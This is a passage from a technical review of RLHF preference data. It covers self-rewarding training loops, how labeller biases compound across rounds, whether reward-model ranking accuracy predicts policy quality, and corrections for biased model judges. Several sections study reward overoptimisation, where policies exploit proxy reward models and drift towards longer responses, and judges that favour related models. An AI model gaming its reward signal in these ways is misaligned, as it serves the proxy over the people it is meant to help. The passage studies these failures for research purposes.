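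With the most reliable options, the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed in each round and the policies reached higher gold scores. The improvements shrank over time, and most methods gained little after the third round. Policies trained in the first round overoptimised severely, and their gold scores fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, gold scores stayed positive even at that divergence, however the researchers combined the preference data.

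Some overoptimisation remained. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, because an average can hide disagreement about the highest-scoring responses. In every round, the two distributions diverged again once the policy had moved far from its starting point.

In these results, further rounds provided more useful comparisons as well as more of them. A reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 pairs did better in the fourth round than in the first, so comparisons of the newer policy's responses were more useful than the same number of comparisons of the original model's. Pooling the pairs from all rounds did better still, but by the fourth round it gave the reward model 4,000 pairs. Gao and colleagues had found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons do little better than chance. A sample of 1,000 pairs from all rounds was only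 slightly better than the latest 1,000, so the main advantage of pooling was probably the larger number of labels.

The policy's starting point made a large difference. When each policy continued from the previous one, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that restarted from the original model improved every round with data chosen the same way. Blending the weights helped on average, but the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover. The drawback of restarting is that each policy has to relearn everything from its reward model.

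With the larger reward models, averaging the scores from all rounds or taking the lowest score worked almost as well as pooling the data. The ranking of the options may therefore change at the scale of a commercial model. The gold model was also perfectly consistent and never changed, so the experiment shows how well a loop can work when the labels do not get worse.

### Policies that label their own responses

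In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, Llama 2 70B wrote four responses to each prompt and scored each one three times out of 5. The responses with the highest and lowest average scores became a preference pair. The first version of the model had learned only from human-written answers and human rankings, so the three versions include just two rounds of training on the model's own labels, with 3,964 and 6,942 pairs:

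| Version | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| 2 | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| 3 | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The win rates are based on GPT-4's judgments, and model judges tend to favour longer responses. Responses became 2.3 times as long, so some of the increase may reflect length rather than quality. The researchers also compared responses to 50 instructions themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and later versions had a larger advantage over a baseline model. This supports the finding that later versions were better, but 50 instructions are too few to show how much of the gain is due to length.

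Scores on several tests with fixed answers fell between the first and third versions. Accuracy dropped from 57.5% to 53.1% on difficult science questions and from 35.5% to 31.9% on factual questions, but did not change on a broad knowledge test. Yuan and colleagues consider the results roughly stable and note that their training prompts were mostly unrelated to such tasks.

The evidence that the model became a better judge is limited. Before any self-labelling, training on 1,630 examples based on human rankings raised its agreement with people from 65.1% to 78.7%. Two rounds of training on its own labels added only 3 points. The test covers about 190 prompts and 500 pairs, so each figure has a margin of error of 3 to 4 points.

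The loop also relied on two outside models. A fixed model wrote the new prompts, and Claude 2 compared versions of the policy during training to determine when to stop. Both could have kept the policy from drifting in ways that its own labels would have rewarded.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes an attempt to train the judge along with the policy. Llama 3 8B wrote seven responses to each prompt and judged each one 11 times. The same model then acted as a "meta-judge", comparing two of its own judgments of the same response and choosing the more accurate one. These choices became preference pairs for training the judge. The process ran for four rounds of 5,000 prompts each, and the judge was trained only in the first two.

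To limit length, the researchers chose the shortest response among those scoring close to the best, and used the longest among those scoring close to the worst as the rejected response. Suppose a prompt's responses score between 3.0 and 4.8, and those within 0.18 points of the top, a tenth of that range, count as equally good. A 1,500-character response scoring 4.7 would then be chosen over a 2,500-character response scoring 4.8.

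The table compares this method with ordinary self-rewarding under the same kind of length control. GPT-4 judged the win rates, with a correction for length, and agreement is with human rankings:

| Round | Self-rewarding, win rate | Self-rewarding, agreement | Meta-rewarding, win rate | Meta-rewarding, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.5% | 63.2% | 25.5% | 63.2% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 63.0% | 27.9% | 57.7% |
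| 2 | 30.4% | 64.1% | 32.7% | 66.6% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 60.2% | 35.5% | 63.4% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 61.5% | 39.4% | 63.0% |

Average response length stayed between 1,940 and 2,064 characters, so longer responses cannot explain these gains. Length stayed stable partly because the researchers strengthened the length control in later rounds. With the control off in the fourth round, the meta-rewarding policy's responses averaged 2,212 characters instead of 2,003.

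With meta-rewarding, the win rate rose by 14 points, but the judge's agreement with people ended where it started. The researchers suggest that agreement fell after the second round because the judge had adapted to model-written responses, while the test used human-written ones. On responses from the starting model, the judge's agreement with GPT-4 rose from 51.5% to 57.4%, but that test had only 170 pairs, so the margin of error was about 7 points. These results suggest that a policy can keep improving in GPT-4's ratings even if its own judgment does not improve. Without human ratings of the policies, it is unclear how much of this improvement people would notice.

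Ordinary self-rewarding gained only 0.6 points in the last round. On a second benchmark with harder questions, its score fell from 28.2% to 27.3%, which is within the margin of error. Four rounds are too few to tell whether the method had reached a limit.

The meta-judge became much more biased after only one round of training in the loop. When it compared two judgments with different scores, it chose the one with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. When the scores were equal, it chose the judgment in first position 48% of the time in the first round and 88% in the second. As a result, the judge's average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good responses from better ones.

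An outside labeller does not always produce better results. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the researchers also used a separate 34-billion-parameter reward model to choose the preference pairs in the first round. The resulting policy had a win rate of 24.6%, compared with 27.9% for the policy that used its own judgments. The researchers suspect that the reward model was biased towards long responses.

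### Two ways to make self-training more reliable

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, argue that self-rewarding goes wrong partly because it forces a firm choice between responses of similar quality. They worked with models of around 7 billion parameters, which they consider too weak to judge responses by prompt, so they ranked responses by the policy's implicit reward from DPO. The previous round's model ranked the same responses, and the agreement between the two rankings determined how much to trust the labels. If $C$ is this consistency, the loss for a pair is

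$$C\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\text{label}) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\text{reversed label})$$

This is the same as training on a soft label, such as 80/20 when $C = 0.8$. Wang, He and colleagues report that their method makes rewards more consistent between rounds and produces better policies than ordinary self-rewarding.

The method can detect choices that change from one round to the next, such as those between nearly equal responses, but not a bias shared by the current model and its predecessor. If both favour long responses, their rankings will agree and the biased labels will get a high weight. The paper also proves that a version of the loop without this correction converges, but the proof concerns the training loss and does not show that the final labels match anyone's preferences.

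In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) trained a judge, Llama 3 70B, on pairs of responses where the better one was already known. For each instruction, a model wrote a normal response, then a slightly different instruction and a good response to that one. The second response should be worse for the original instruction, so the researchers labeled it as rejected. The judge wrote up to 15 explanations and verdicts for each pair, and the researchers kept one that reached the right verdict. They fine-tuned the judge on these explanations and repeated the process, starting each round of fine-tuning from the original Llama model.

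The table shows the judge's accuracy on RewardBench and its agreement with human labels on two other datasets:

| Round | RewardBench | MT-Bench, human labels | HelpSteer2, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 75.4% | 77.8% | 65.5% |
| 1 | 83.9% | 79.0% | 68.4% |
| 2 | 86.0% | 78.7% | 69.5% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 78.9% | 70.8% |
| 4 | 87.7% | 77.5% | 71.4% |
| 5 | 88.3% | 78.9% | 71.0% |

About two thirds of the gain on RewardBench came in the first round, which used explanations written by another model, Mixtral. The same judge scored 85.6% on RewardBench when trained on about 10,000 human annotations from HelpSteer2, slightly below its score when trained on the constructed pairs. The gains were much smaller on test sets labeled by people. Agreement with those labels rose by 5.5 points on HelpSteer2 and by only about 1 point on MT-Bench.

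One possible reason is that the constructed pairs mainly teach a judge to notice when a well-written response answers the wrong question, while comparing two relevant replies also takes other skills. But the judge's mistakes cannot accumulate in the labels, because the way each pair was written determines which response is better. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues tested only the judge, so their results don't show whether a policy trained on its labels would improve in the same way.

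### How copied errors add up

A simple calculation shows how quickly labels could deteriorate if each labeller learned only from the one before it. Suppose a model reproduces 90% of a set of human labels. The next model learns from that model's labels and reproduces 90% of them, and each later model does the same. If every model's copying errors are independent of the earlier ones, the share of labels that still match the human ones follows the rule

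$$a_{g+1} = 0.9\,a_g + 0.1\,(1 - a_g)$$

where $a_g$ is the accuracy of generation $g$. The last term is there because a new error on a pair that was already wrong restores the human label. Accuracy is 90% in generation one, then 82%, 75.6% and 70.5% in generations two to four. In general,

$$a_g = 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8^g$$

so every generation removes a fifth of the remaining advantage over guessing. By generation ten, accuracy is down to 55%.

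Real labellers should do better than this calculation suggests if their errors are random. The calculation treats labels as if a model copied them one by one, but a trained labeller fits a pattern to thousands of labels, so random mistakes largely cancel out.

Random labelling mistakes can average out in training, but a consistent bias passes to the next generation. Suppose a labeller's 10% error rate consists of 4 percentage points of random mistakes and 6 points from favouring longer responses. A student trained on its labels can learn to ignore the random mistakes but will learn the preference for length. If each new student adds 4 points of random mistakes of its own, accuracy stays at 90% in every generation, but the length bias pushes the policy towards longer responses each time.

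### Errors that cancel and errors that grow

The formula behind DPO shows what this does to a policy. In one round of ideal training, the new policy equals the reference policy multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled. If each round uses the previous policy as its reference, these factors multiply, and after $t$ rounds

$$\pi_t(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{s=1}^{t} r_s(x,y)\Big)$$

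where $r_s$ is the score from round $s$. Each score is the sum of the response's true quality, any bias that the labellers of all rounds share, and an error specific to that round. Over $t$ rounds, the contributions of quality and shared bias both grow in proportion to $t$. Independent errors partly cancel, so their total grows only with $\sqrt{t}$.

Take two responses, A and B, that are equally likely at the start. A's true score is 0.2 higher, and $\beta$ is 1. In one version of the loop, the labeller's error in the difference between the scores is new each round, with a standard deviation of 0.3. In the other, the labeller always adds 0.3 to B's score:

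| Rounds | New errors each round: chance that B ends up more likely than A | Shared bias: probability of B relative to A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 52% |
| 4 | 9% | 60% |
| 9 | 2% | 71% |
| 25 | less than 0.1% | 92% |

More rounds make the policy more reliable if the errors are independent, but more biased if they are not. If the shared bias were only 0.1, A would still gain in every round. A judge with constant, mediocre accuracy can therefore keep improving a policy, which is consistent with the rising win rates and flat agreement in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*.

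The formula also shows that the KL penalty gives less protection than it seems to. Four rounds with $\beta = 0.1$ give the same policy as one round with $\beta = 0.025$ against the average of the four scores. A penalty measured from the previous policy limits each step but not the total distance. Restarting from the original model each round, as Wolf and colleagues did in their most reliable runs, avoids this problem.

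A related theoretical paper, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach et al., 2024), analyses models that train on selected samples of their own output, without rejected responses. According to the summary in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026), repeated selection implicitly optimises whatever fixed preference guides the choices, the main risk is that biases get stronger, and adding real data stabilises the process.

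The arithmetic is similar to that for DPO. If people choose from many samples according to Bradley–Terry scores, and the next model learns to imitate their choices, each round multiplies a sample's probability by $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its score. Whether this counts as improvement depends on whose preferences $r$ represents and whether everyone wants the same thing.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) illustrates both points with image models trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. The preference used in the experiment favoured aeroplanes most, and their share grew with each round of retraining. This satisfies the average preference but would not help a user who wants a picture of a frog. When an adversary made some of the choices, adding a limited amount of real data did not undo the effect. An adversary differs from an ordinary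 labelling bias, but the result shows that a small share of real data does not always stabilise the loop.

Human preferences may also change in response to the model. The loop then has a different equilibrium than it would with fixed preferences, and *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* identifies drifting preferences and a loss of diversity as the main risks. Bai and colleagues saw a possible sign of such a change when they found smaller Elo differences between some models than in an earlier experiment. They mainly attribute this to a change in how the models sampled text, but add that the crowdworkers' expectations may have changed after they had worked with better models. Fresh human labels may therefore not be a completely fixed standard.

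### When a model learns to agree with itself

The most extreme form of self-labelling rewards a model for whatever it already considers likely. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a loop in which a response's reward is its log-probability under the current policy. If $r = \log \pi_t$, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ equals $\pi_t^{1/\beta}$, and an ideal round of training gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_t(y\mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

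With $\beta = 1$, every round squares the probabilities and rescales them. A model that gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% gives the first answer 69% of the time after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. This helps if the more likely answer is usually the better one, because the model makes fewer random mistakes. If the more likely answer is wrong, the model gives that wrong answer more often after each round. The loop uses no outside information, so training cannot distinguish the two cases.

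Self-rewarding with a judge prompt is less extreme, because a model can give a low score to a response it was likely to write. The two loops become more alike if the judge gives higher scores to familiar text, as some research on self-preference suggests it does.

*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) reports a small test with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The model answered 64 multiple-choice questions, each with ten options, by giving a single letter, and received a reward for agreeing with its own sampled answers. When the model collapsed, it mostly settled on the same letter for all the questions. A preference for one letter could spread to every question because they all shared the parameters that training adjusted.

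A large enough exploration bonus prevented the collapse. In two of the settings, a model that had already collapsed needed a larger bonus to recover than a model with varied answers needed to avoid collapse. Similarly, Wolf and colleagues found that policies that continued from an overoptimised predecessor often failed to recover, even though the labels came from the same reliable gold model. The Qwen test involved no preference labels, and single-letter answers leave far less room for variety than full responses, so the bonus size that worked there does not show what a language-model assistant would need.

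## Can proxy scores show which preference data are better?

Proxy scores can reveal badly damaged preference data, but they are a weak basis for choosing between two reasonably good datasets. The method that takes the least compute is to train a reward model on each dataset and compare how accurately the two models rank held-out responses. This accuracy predicts fairly well how useful a reward model will be for picking the best of several responses, but it predicts the quality of a policy trained with reinforcement learning much less reliably.

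### From ranking accuracy to a better policy

The share of held-out pairs that a reward model ranks correctly is its ranking accuracy:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(r) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{S}} \mathbf{1}\big[r(x,y_w) > r(x,y_l)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the test set, and the bracket is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Only the order of the scores matters, so a reward model that scores two responses 0.51 and 0.50 gets the same credit as one that scores them 5 and −5. Comparing two datasets fairly requires testing both reward models on the same independently labelled pairs.

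Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, analyse the simplest case, in which the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise and both are normally distributed. Accuracy then determines how much of any gain in proxy score is a real gain in quality, and their equations reduce to

$$\text{real share} = \cos^2\big(\pi\,(1-\mathrm{Acc})\big)$$

At 60% accuracy, about 10% of a proxy gain is real. The share is 50% at 75% accuracy and 90% at 90%. If reward models behaved like this, a developer could rank datasets by accuracy alone.

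To find out how far they depart from it, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct on more than 100,000 preference pairs, randomly flipping a different share of the labels for each model. Each model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 combinations. They optimised a policy against each model in two ways, by choosing the best of 1,280 responses and by reinforcement learning with the PPO algorithm, without a KL penalty.

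They measured success as a share of the possible gain. If the gold score starts at 1, reaches 3 when the policy trains on the gold model itself and reaches 2.5 when it trains on a proxy, the proxy has achieved 75% of the gain. The table shows how well accuracy on RewardBench predicted this share:

| Measure | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation (similarity of the two rankings) | 0.75 | 0.61 |
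| Average of 1/rank for the policy from the most accurate proxy | 0.63 | 0.52 |

A developer who always chose the second-best of the nine policies would score 0.5 on the last measure, and one who chose at random would score about 0.31. Accuracy is therefore useful, but proxies with similar accuracy often produced quite different policies.

The correlations are uncertain. When Wen and colleagues varied the KL penalty with the same reward models, the Spearman correlation was 0.48 with no penalty, 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05 and 0.63 with a penalty of 0.10. The 0.48 is well below the 0.61 in the table, although the setting appears to be the same. Differences of 0.1 between such correlations may therefore mean little.

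Test sets with five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for reinforcement learning. Matching the type of prompt did not guarantee a strong correlation either. Accuracy on mathematics problems correlated with mathematics results at 0.61 for best-of-n, but at only 0.15 for reinforcement learning.

Random flips are also the easiest kind of damage to detect, because they make a reward model worse in every area. Wen and colleagues also trained ten reward models on different amounts of the same data, from a tenth to all of it. Accuracy predicted best-of-n results much less well among these models than among reward models of different sizes trained on the same data. Wen and colleagues suggest that the ten models were too similar to one another. A small difference in accuracy between reward models trained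 on similar datasets may therefore be mostly noise.

### A benchmark that works for selection but not for training

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested both uses of a reward model on a larger scale. Their benchmark contains 1,865 prompts in six areas. In five of them, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

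For the best-of-n test, an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven other benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. Each of 113 reward models then chose one response per prompt. The reward models' benchmark scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their choices. The reward models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation more likely.

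Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models to train the same Tülu model with PPO. The model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training. DPO on the preference data used to train many of the reward models gives 60.3. The weakest reward models led to worse policies, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to policies about as good as the DPO model. For each reward model, the researchers report the best checkpoint across several training settings, which may hide some differences.

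Some high-scoring reward models produced much worse policies. This happened when the reward model was built on Llama 3.1 Instruct and the policy was a Tülu model, although both descend from the same base model. It also happened when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in reinforcement learning. Other benchmarks had the same weakness.

The second problem directly affects the choice of data. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two collections: the Tülu mix, with 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o, and the Skywork mix, with 80,000 pairs selected from existing datasets. The table shows the best results for reward models built on the Tülu model, for the whole benchmark and for three of its six areas. "Focus" tests whether a reward model prefers an answer to the question over an answer to a slightly different question.

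| Training data | Average | Factuality | Focus | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu mix | 63.5 | 74.3 | 71.3 | 81.1 |
| Skywork mix | 66.7 | 62.9 | 93.7 | 88.0 |
| Both | 68.2 | 73.3 | 88.9 | 89.8 |

The Skywork data are 3.2 points better on the benchmark average, but a developer who cares most about factual errors would choose the Tülu data, which lead by 11.4 points in that area. Choosing data by the average would also have been the wrong choice for reinforcement learning on the Tülu prompts, where reward models trained only on Skywork data led to significantly worse policies.

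A benchmark can also become less useful as developers compete on it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse policies. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the original and new versions agreed less for other developers' reward models than for their own, which suggests that some developers had tuned their models to the original benchmark.

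Tests designed for a particular use may predict downstream results better. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs in which both responses are accurate and relevant, but only one meets a specific user's needs. The best model they tested reached 75.94% in its strongest area. They report that accuracy on these pairs predicts the results of best-of-n and PPO better than earlier personalisation benchmarks do. This is partly to be expected, because they graded the final policies on the same kind of personal criteria they used to build the pairs.

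### Why an accurate reward model can train a policy slowly

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models produce better policies than highly accurate ones. They trained small T5 language models to answer ambiguous factual questions, using reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. They varied accuracy by stopping each reward model's training at different points. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. On all three tasks, the best policy came from a reward model in the middle of the range.

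The evidence for a general rule is weak. The researchers graded the policies with three other reward models, whose accuracies (69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%) were barely higher than those of the best reward models under test. The most accurate reward models had also trained for longer, so training length may matter instead of accuracy. Even if accuracy helps on average, chance will often put one of the many less accurate models first. A correlation across all the models would have been more informative than the location of the peak.

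On relevance and completeness, the reward models that produced the best policies gave more variable scores than the most accurate ones did. This variability may help explain why their policies were better. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy extremely slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses that the policy is likely to write.

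The reason lies in how reinforcement learning changes a policy. In a simple version, every response has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. One training step changes the logit of response $y$ by

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the response's current probability and $\bar r$ is the policy's average score. A response gains only if it scores above average, and a small lead produces a small change.

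Take a prompt with three possible responses and two reward models:

| Response | Starting probability | True quality | Score from model 1 | Score from model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.4 | 0.98 | −1.00 |
| Bad | 1% | 0.0 | −1.00 | 0.00 |

Model 1 ranks all three pairs correctly. Model 2 ranks the bad response above the mediocre one, so its accuracy is 67%. Under model 1, the average score is 0.97, and one step raises the logit of the good response by 0.015 and that of the mediocre response by 0.005. The probability of the good response rises only from 50% to 50.3%. Under model 2, the average score is 0.01, and one step raises the logit of the good response by 0.495 and lowers that of the mediocre response by the same amount. The probability of the good response rises to 72.7%. Average true quality rises from 0.696 to 0.698 with model 1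 and to 0.832 with model 2, even though model 2 is less accurate.

Both models' scores span the full range from −1 to 1, so rescaling them would not remove the difference. The models differ in reward variance, which is the average squared distance between a response's score and the policy's average score, weighted by how likely each response is. The variance is 0.04 for model 1 and 0.99 for model 2. Razin and colleagues prove that the minimum time for a given improvement is proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes this minimum ten times longer.

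Best-of-n sampling does not have this problem, because it picks the highest-scoring response however small its lead. This probably explains part of the difference between the two uses that both Wen and colleagues and Malik and colleagues found.

Razin and colleagues tested the idea on Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with another reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold standard. They trained five proxies on gold-labelled pairs, varying how many of the pairs came from the policy itself. They also made a sixth reward model by squeezing the gold scores closer together without changing their order. The table shows four of the six:

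| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mix | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other models' responses | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed gold scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed gold scores raised the policy's true score significantly more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes through the data, a proxy worked better than the gold model itself. After one pass, the correlation with the gain in gold score was 0.83 for reward variance and −0.51 for accuracy on other models' responses. An average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The correlation for accuracy was negative partly because the researchers tested few models and deliberately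 included a perfectly accurate one with low variance. They note that accuracy does not always correlate negatively with the gain.

Speed is also only part of quality. With longer training, the gold scores of policies trained on proxies levelled off sooner and could begin to fall, and policies trained with accurate reward models usually reached a given gold score with a smaller KL divergence. High variance does not help if the scores rank responses wrongly. Among four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score but not in the gold score. Which of the four worked best also depended on the starting policy.

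The number of training steps can affect a comparison of human and model labels. Soft labels and random errors both reduce the gaps between a reward model's scores, so two sets of labels that favour the same responses could train a policy at different speeds. Comparing the two policies at several points in training, and at similar KL divergences, would help to show whether one policy is behind because its labels are worse or because it learns from them more slowly.

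### Which errors matter

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, go further and classify errors in a reward model's scores by their effect on training:

| Error | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| A bad response scores higher than the best one | Harmful: the policy learns to write the bad response |
| A bad but likely response gets a middling score | Harmful: the policy can get stuck on it for a long time |
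| A response has a wrong score, but one below the policy's starting average | Harmless, unless it is the best response |
| A response that the policy almost never writes has a wrong score | Harmless |
| A mediocre response, more likely than the best one, gets a very low score | Can be helpful |

The last row follows from the same formula. Suppose the best response has a true score of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a score of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and a bad one has a score of −1 and the remaining 79%. The policy's average score is −0.62. In one step, the logit of the best response rises by $0.01 \times 1.62 = 0.016$ and that of the mediocre response by $0.20 \times 1.42 = 0.284$, more than 17 times as much. The policy therefore moves mainly towards the mediocre response. Once it produces little else, the average is close to 0.8. The best response then scores only about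 0.2 above average and has a tiny probability, so the policy almost stops improving. If a labelling error gives the mediocre response a score of −1 instead, only the best response is above average, and its probability grows from the first step.

The same thing can happen with partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, one of which it already followed much more often than the other. When the model earned half a point for each instruction, it sometimes learned only the easier one, but it could learn both when it was rewarded only for following both.

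The harm from a wrong label therefore depends on the policy as well as the pair. An error matters little if it concerns a poor response that the policy is already moving away from, but it can matter a lot if it raises the score of a poor response that the policy often writes. Shang and colleagues account for this with a modified accuracy that counts a ranking error only if a rejected response scores at least as high as the policy's average. For example, if the average is 0.5 and the chosen response scores 0.1, the error counts when the rejected response scores 0.9 but not when it scores 0.3.

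There are several reasons not to dismiss errors as harmless too quickly:

- The theory covers a single prompt and a simplified policy. A real reward model learns general patterns, so a wrong label on a rare response can also change the scores of common ones.
- The guarantee for rare responses weakens as training continues, and it does not cover best-of-n sampling, which can pick out a rare response with a wrongly high score.
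- The classification depends on the starting policy. An error that does no harm to one model may mislead another.

In practice, the modified measure also improved predictions only modestly. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models, each with 13 different reward models, and compared the resulting gains in gold score with the reward models' accuracy. The modified accuracy usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy, but every version had a correlation below 0.4, and some correlations were negative. Predictions were much worse when accuracy was measured on a general benchmark instead of on the training prompts.

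These correlations are lower than the 0.61 that Wen and colleagues found for reinforcement learning. One likely reason is that Wen and colleagues' reward models differed only in the amount of random error, whereas the 13 models came from different developers and used different data and base models. Comparing human and model labels for the same pairs is an intermediate case, because the reward models can share a base model but the labels differ systematically.

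### Model judges as final evaluators

Instead of using ranking accuracy, a developer can train a policy on each dataset and have a language model compare the results. This captures the effects of training, but the judge may share the labelling model's errors if the two models are related. Ziegler and colleagues saw a similar problem in reusing human labellers as evaluators. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that training and evaluation that rely on the same signal will tend to fail in the same cases.

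Li and colleagues coined the term "preference leakage" in 2025 for a judge's tendency to favour policies trained on data from a related model. The judge and the data source may be the same model, one may descend from the other, or both may belong to the same family. The policy can pick up the source's style, standards or both, and the judge then rewards the traits it shares with the policy. Unlike ordinary self-preference, this can happen even when the judge did not write the text it evaluates.

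The bias can skew comparisons between human and model labels because only the policy trained on model labels has learned from a model related to the judge. Suppose people prefer the policy trained on human labels 53% of the time, which is a score gap of 0.12 in the Bradley–Terry model. If leakage adds 0.2 to the other policy's score, the judge will prefer the policy trained on model labels 52% of the time. This amount of leakage is small, since it would turn a tie into only a 55% win rate, but it can reverse a close result.

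The risk depends on how much of the dataset the related model produced. If it only labelled existing pairs, both policies learn from the same responses, and leakage can occur only through which responses the labels favour. If it also wrote the responses, the policy can imitate its phrasing too. The GPT-4 verdicts in the study by Sharma and colleagues are open to both kinds of leakage. The results of Banerjee and colleagues are at less risk because their judge and labeller came from different developers. The human ratings that Lee and colleagues collected are at the least risk.

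Researchers can measure leakage by training one policy on labels from model A and another on labels from model B, then having both models compare the two policies' outputs. If model A prefers outputs from the policy trained on its own labels 58% of the time, and model B prefers those outputs only 46% of the time, the 12-point difference shows that the result depends on the judge. The average, 52%, is a fairer estimate if the two models' biases are equally strong.

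This method cannot show whether model labels are better than human labels. If both judges favor policies trained on model labels, averaging their scores does not remove that bias, and only human raters can reveal it.

### When a proxy score is enough

Ranking accuracy is well suited to finding broken data. If a processing error swaps the chosen and rejected responses throughout a dataset, a reward model that should be 75% accurate on trusted pairs will be about 25% accurate. Partial damage can also lower accuracy. When Malik and colleagues flipped preferences in the Tülu mix, the resulting reward models scored low on their benchmark, and only low scores were a rough sign of poor policies.

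Accuracy can also help compare two versions of the same dataset, such as before and after careless labels are removed. The prompts, responses and base model stay the same, and accuracy detects random errors best. The difference in accuracy still has to exceed the variation between training runs. If the two versions come from different labellers, a higher score on a shared test set may only show that one labeller's habits are closer to those of the people or models that labelled the test set.

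To justify using a proxy score to choose between human and model labels, researchers would need to show that the score predicts how people rate policies trained on each kind of label. They could have several people and several models label the same pairs, train at least two starting models on each set of labels, and ask new raters to compare the resulting policies. If the proxy ranked the datasets in the same order as the raters did, even when their win rates were close, developers could rely on it in similar cases.

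The human part of such a test can be inexpensive. About 1,000 comparisons give a win rate with a margin of error of 3 points. Dubois and colleagues paid roughly 30 cents per comparison, and at that rate 1,000 comparisons cost about $300 for each pair of policies. Experts would cost more.

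## How far can a few human labels correct many model labels?

A few hundred human labels can remove a judge's average bias from an estimated win rate, but adding thousands of model labels rarely more than doubles the value of those human labels. In training, human labels help more when they target examples the model has probably mislabelled and are weighted more heavily. The best reported result matches a fully human-labelled dataset with 6% to 7% of the human labels, although part of that gain probably has other causes.

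### Correcting a win rate

Suppose a prompted judge compares the responses of policies A and B to 10,000 prompts and chooses A 62% of the time. On another 500 prompts, drawn at random from the same source, the researcher has labels from both the judge and people. There the judge chooses A 61% of the time and people choose A 55% of the time. The judge overstates A by 6 points on the shared pairs, so the researcher subtracts 6 points from the figure for the large set:

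$$62\% + (55\% - 61\%) = 56\%$$

Pooling all 10,500 labels would give 61.7%, because the model labels outnumber the human ones twenty to one. Statisticians call the correction prediction-powered inference. In general,

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \hat z_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (z_i - \hat z_i)$$

where $z$ is 1 if a person chooses A, $\hat z$ is 1 if the judge does, $N$ is the size of the large set and $n$ the size of the small one. The second term cancels the judge's average bias whatever its cause, so the researcher doesn't need to know whether the judge favours length, position or its own model family.

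The price is extra noise. The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat z)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(z - \hat z)}{n}$$

If the judge and the people disagree on 24% of the 500 pairs, the variance of $z - \hat z$ is $0.24 - 0.06^2 = 0.236$, and the standard error of the corrected figure is about 2.2 points. The 500 human labels alone also give a standard error of 2.2 points, so adding the 10,000 model labels doesn't make the estimate noticeably more precise. If the disagreement rate were 10%, the standard error of the corrected figure would fall to about 1.5 points.

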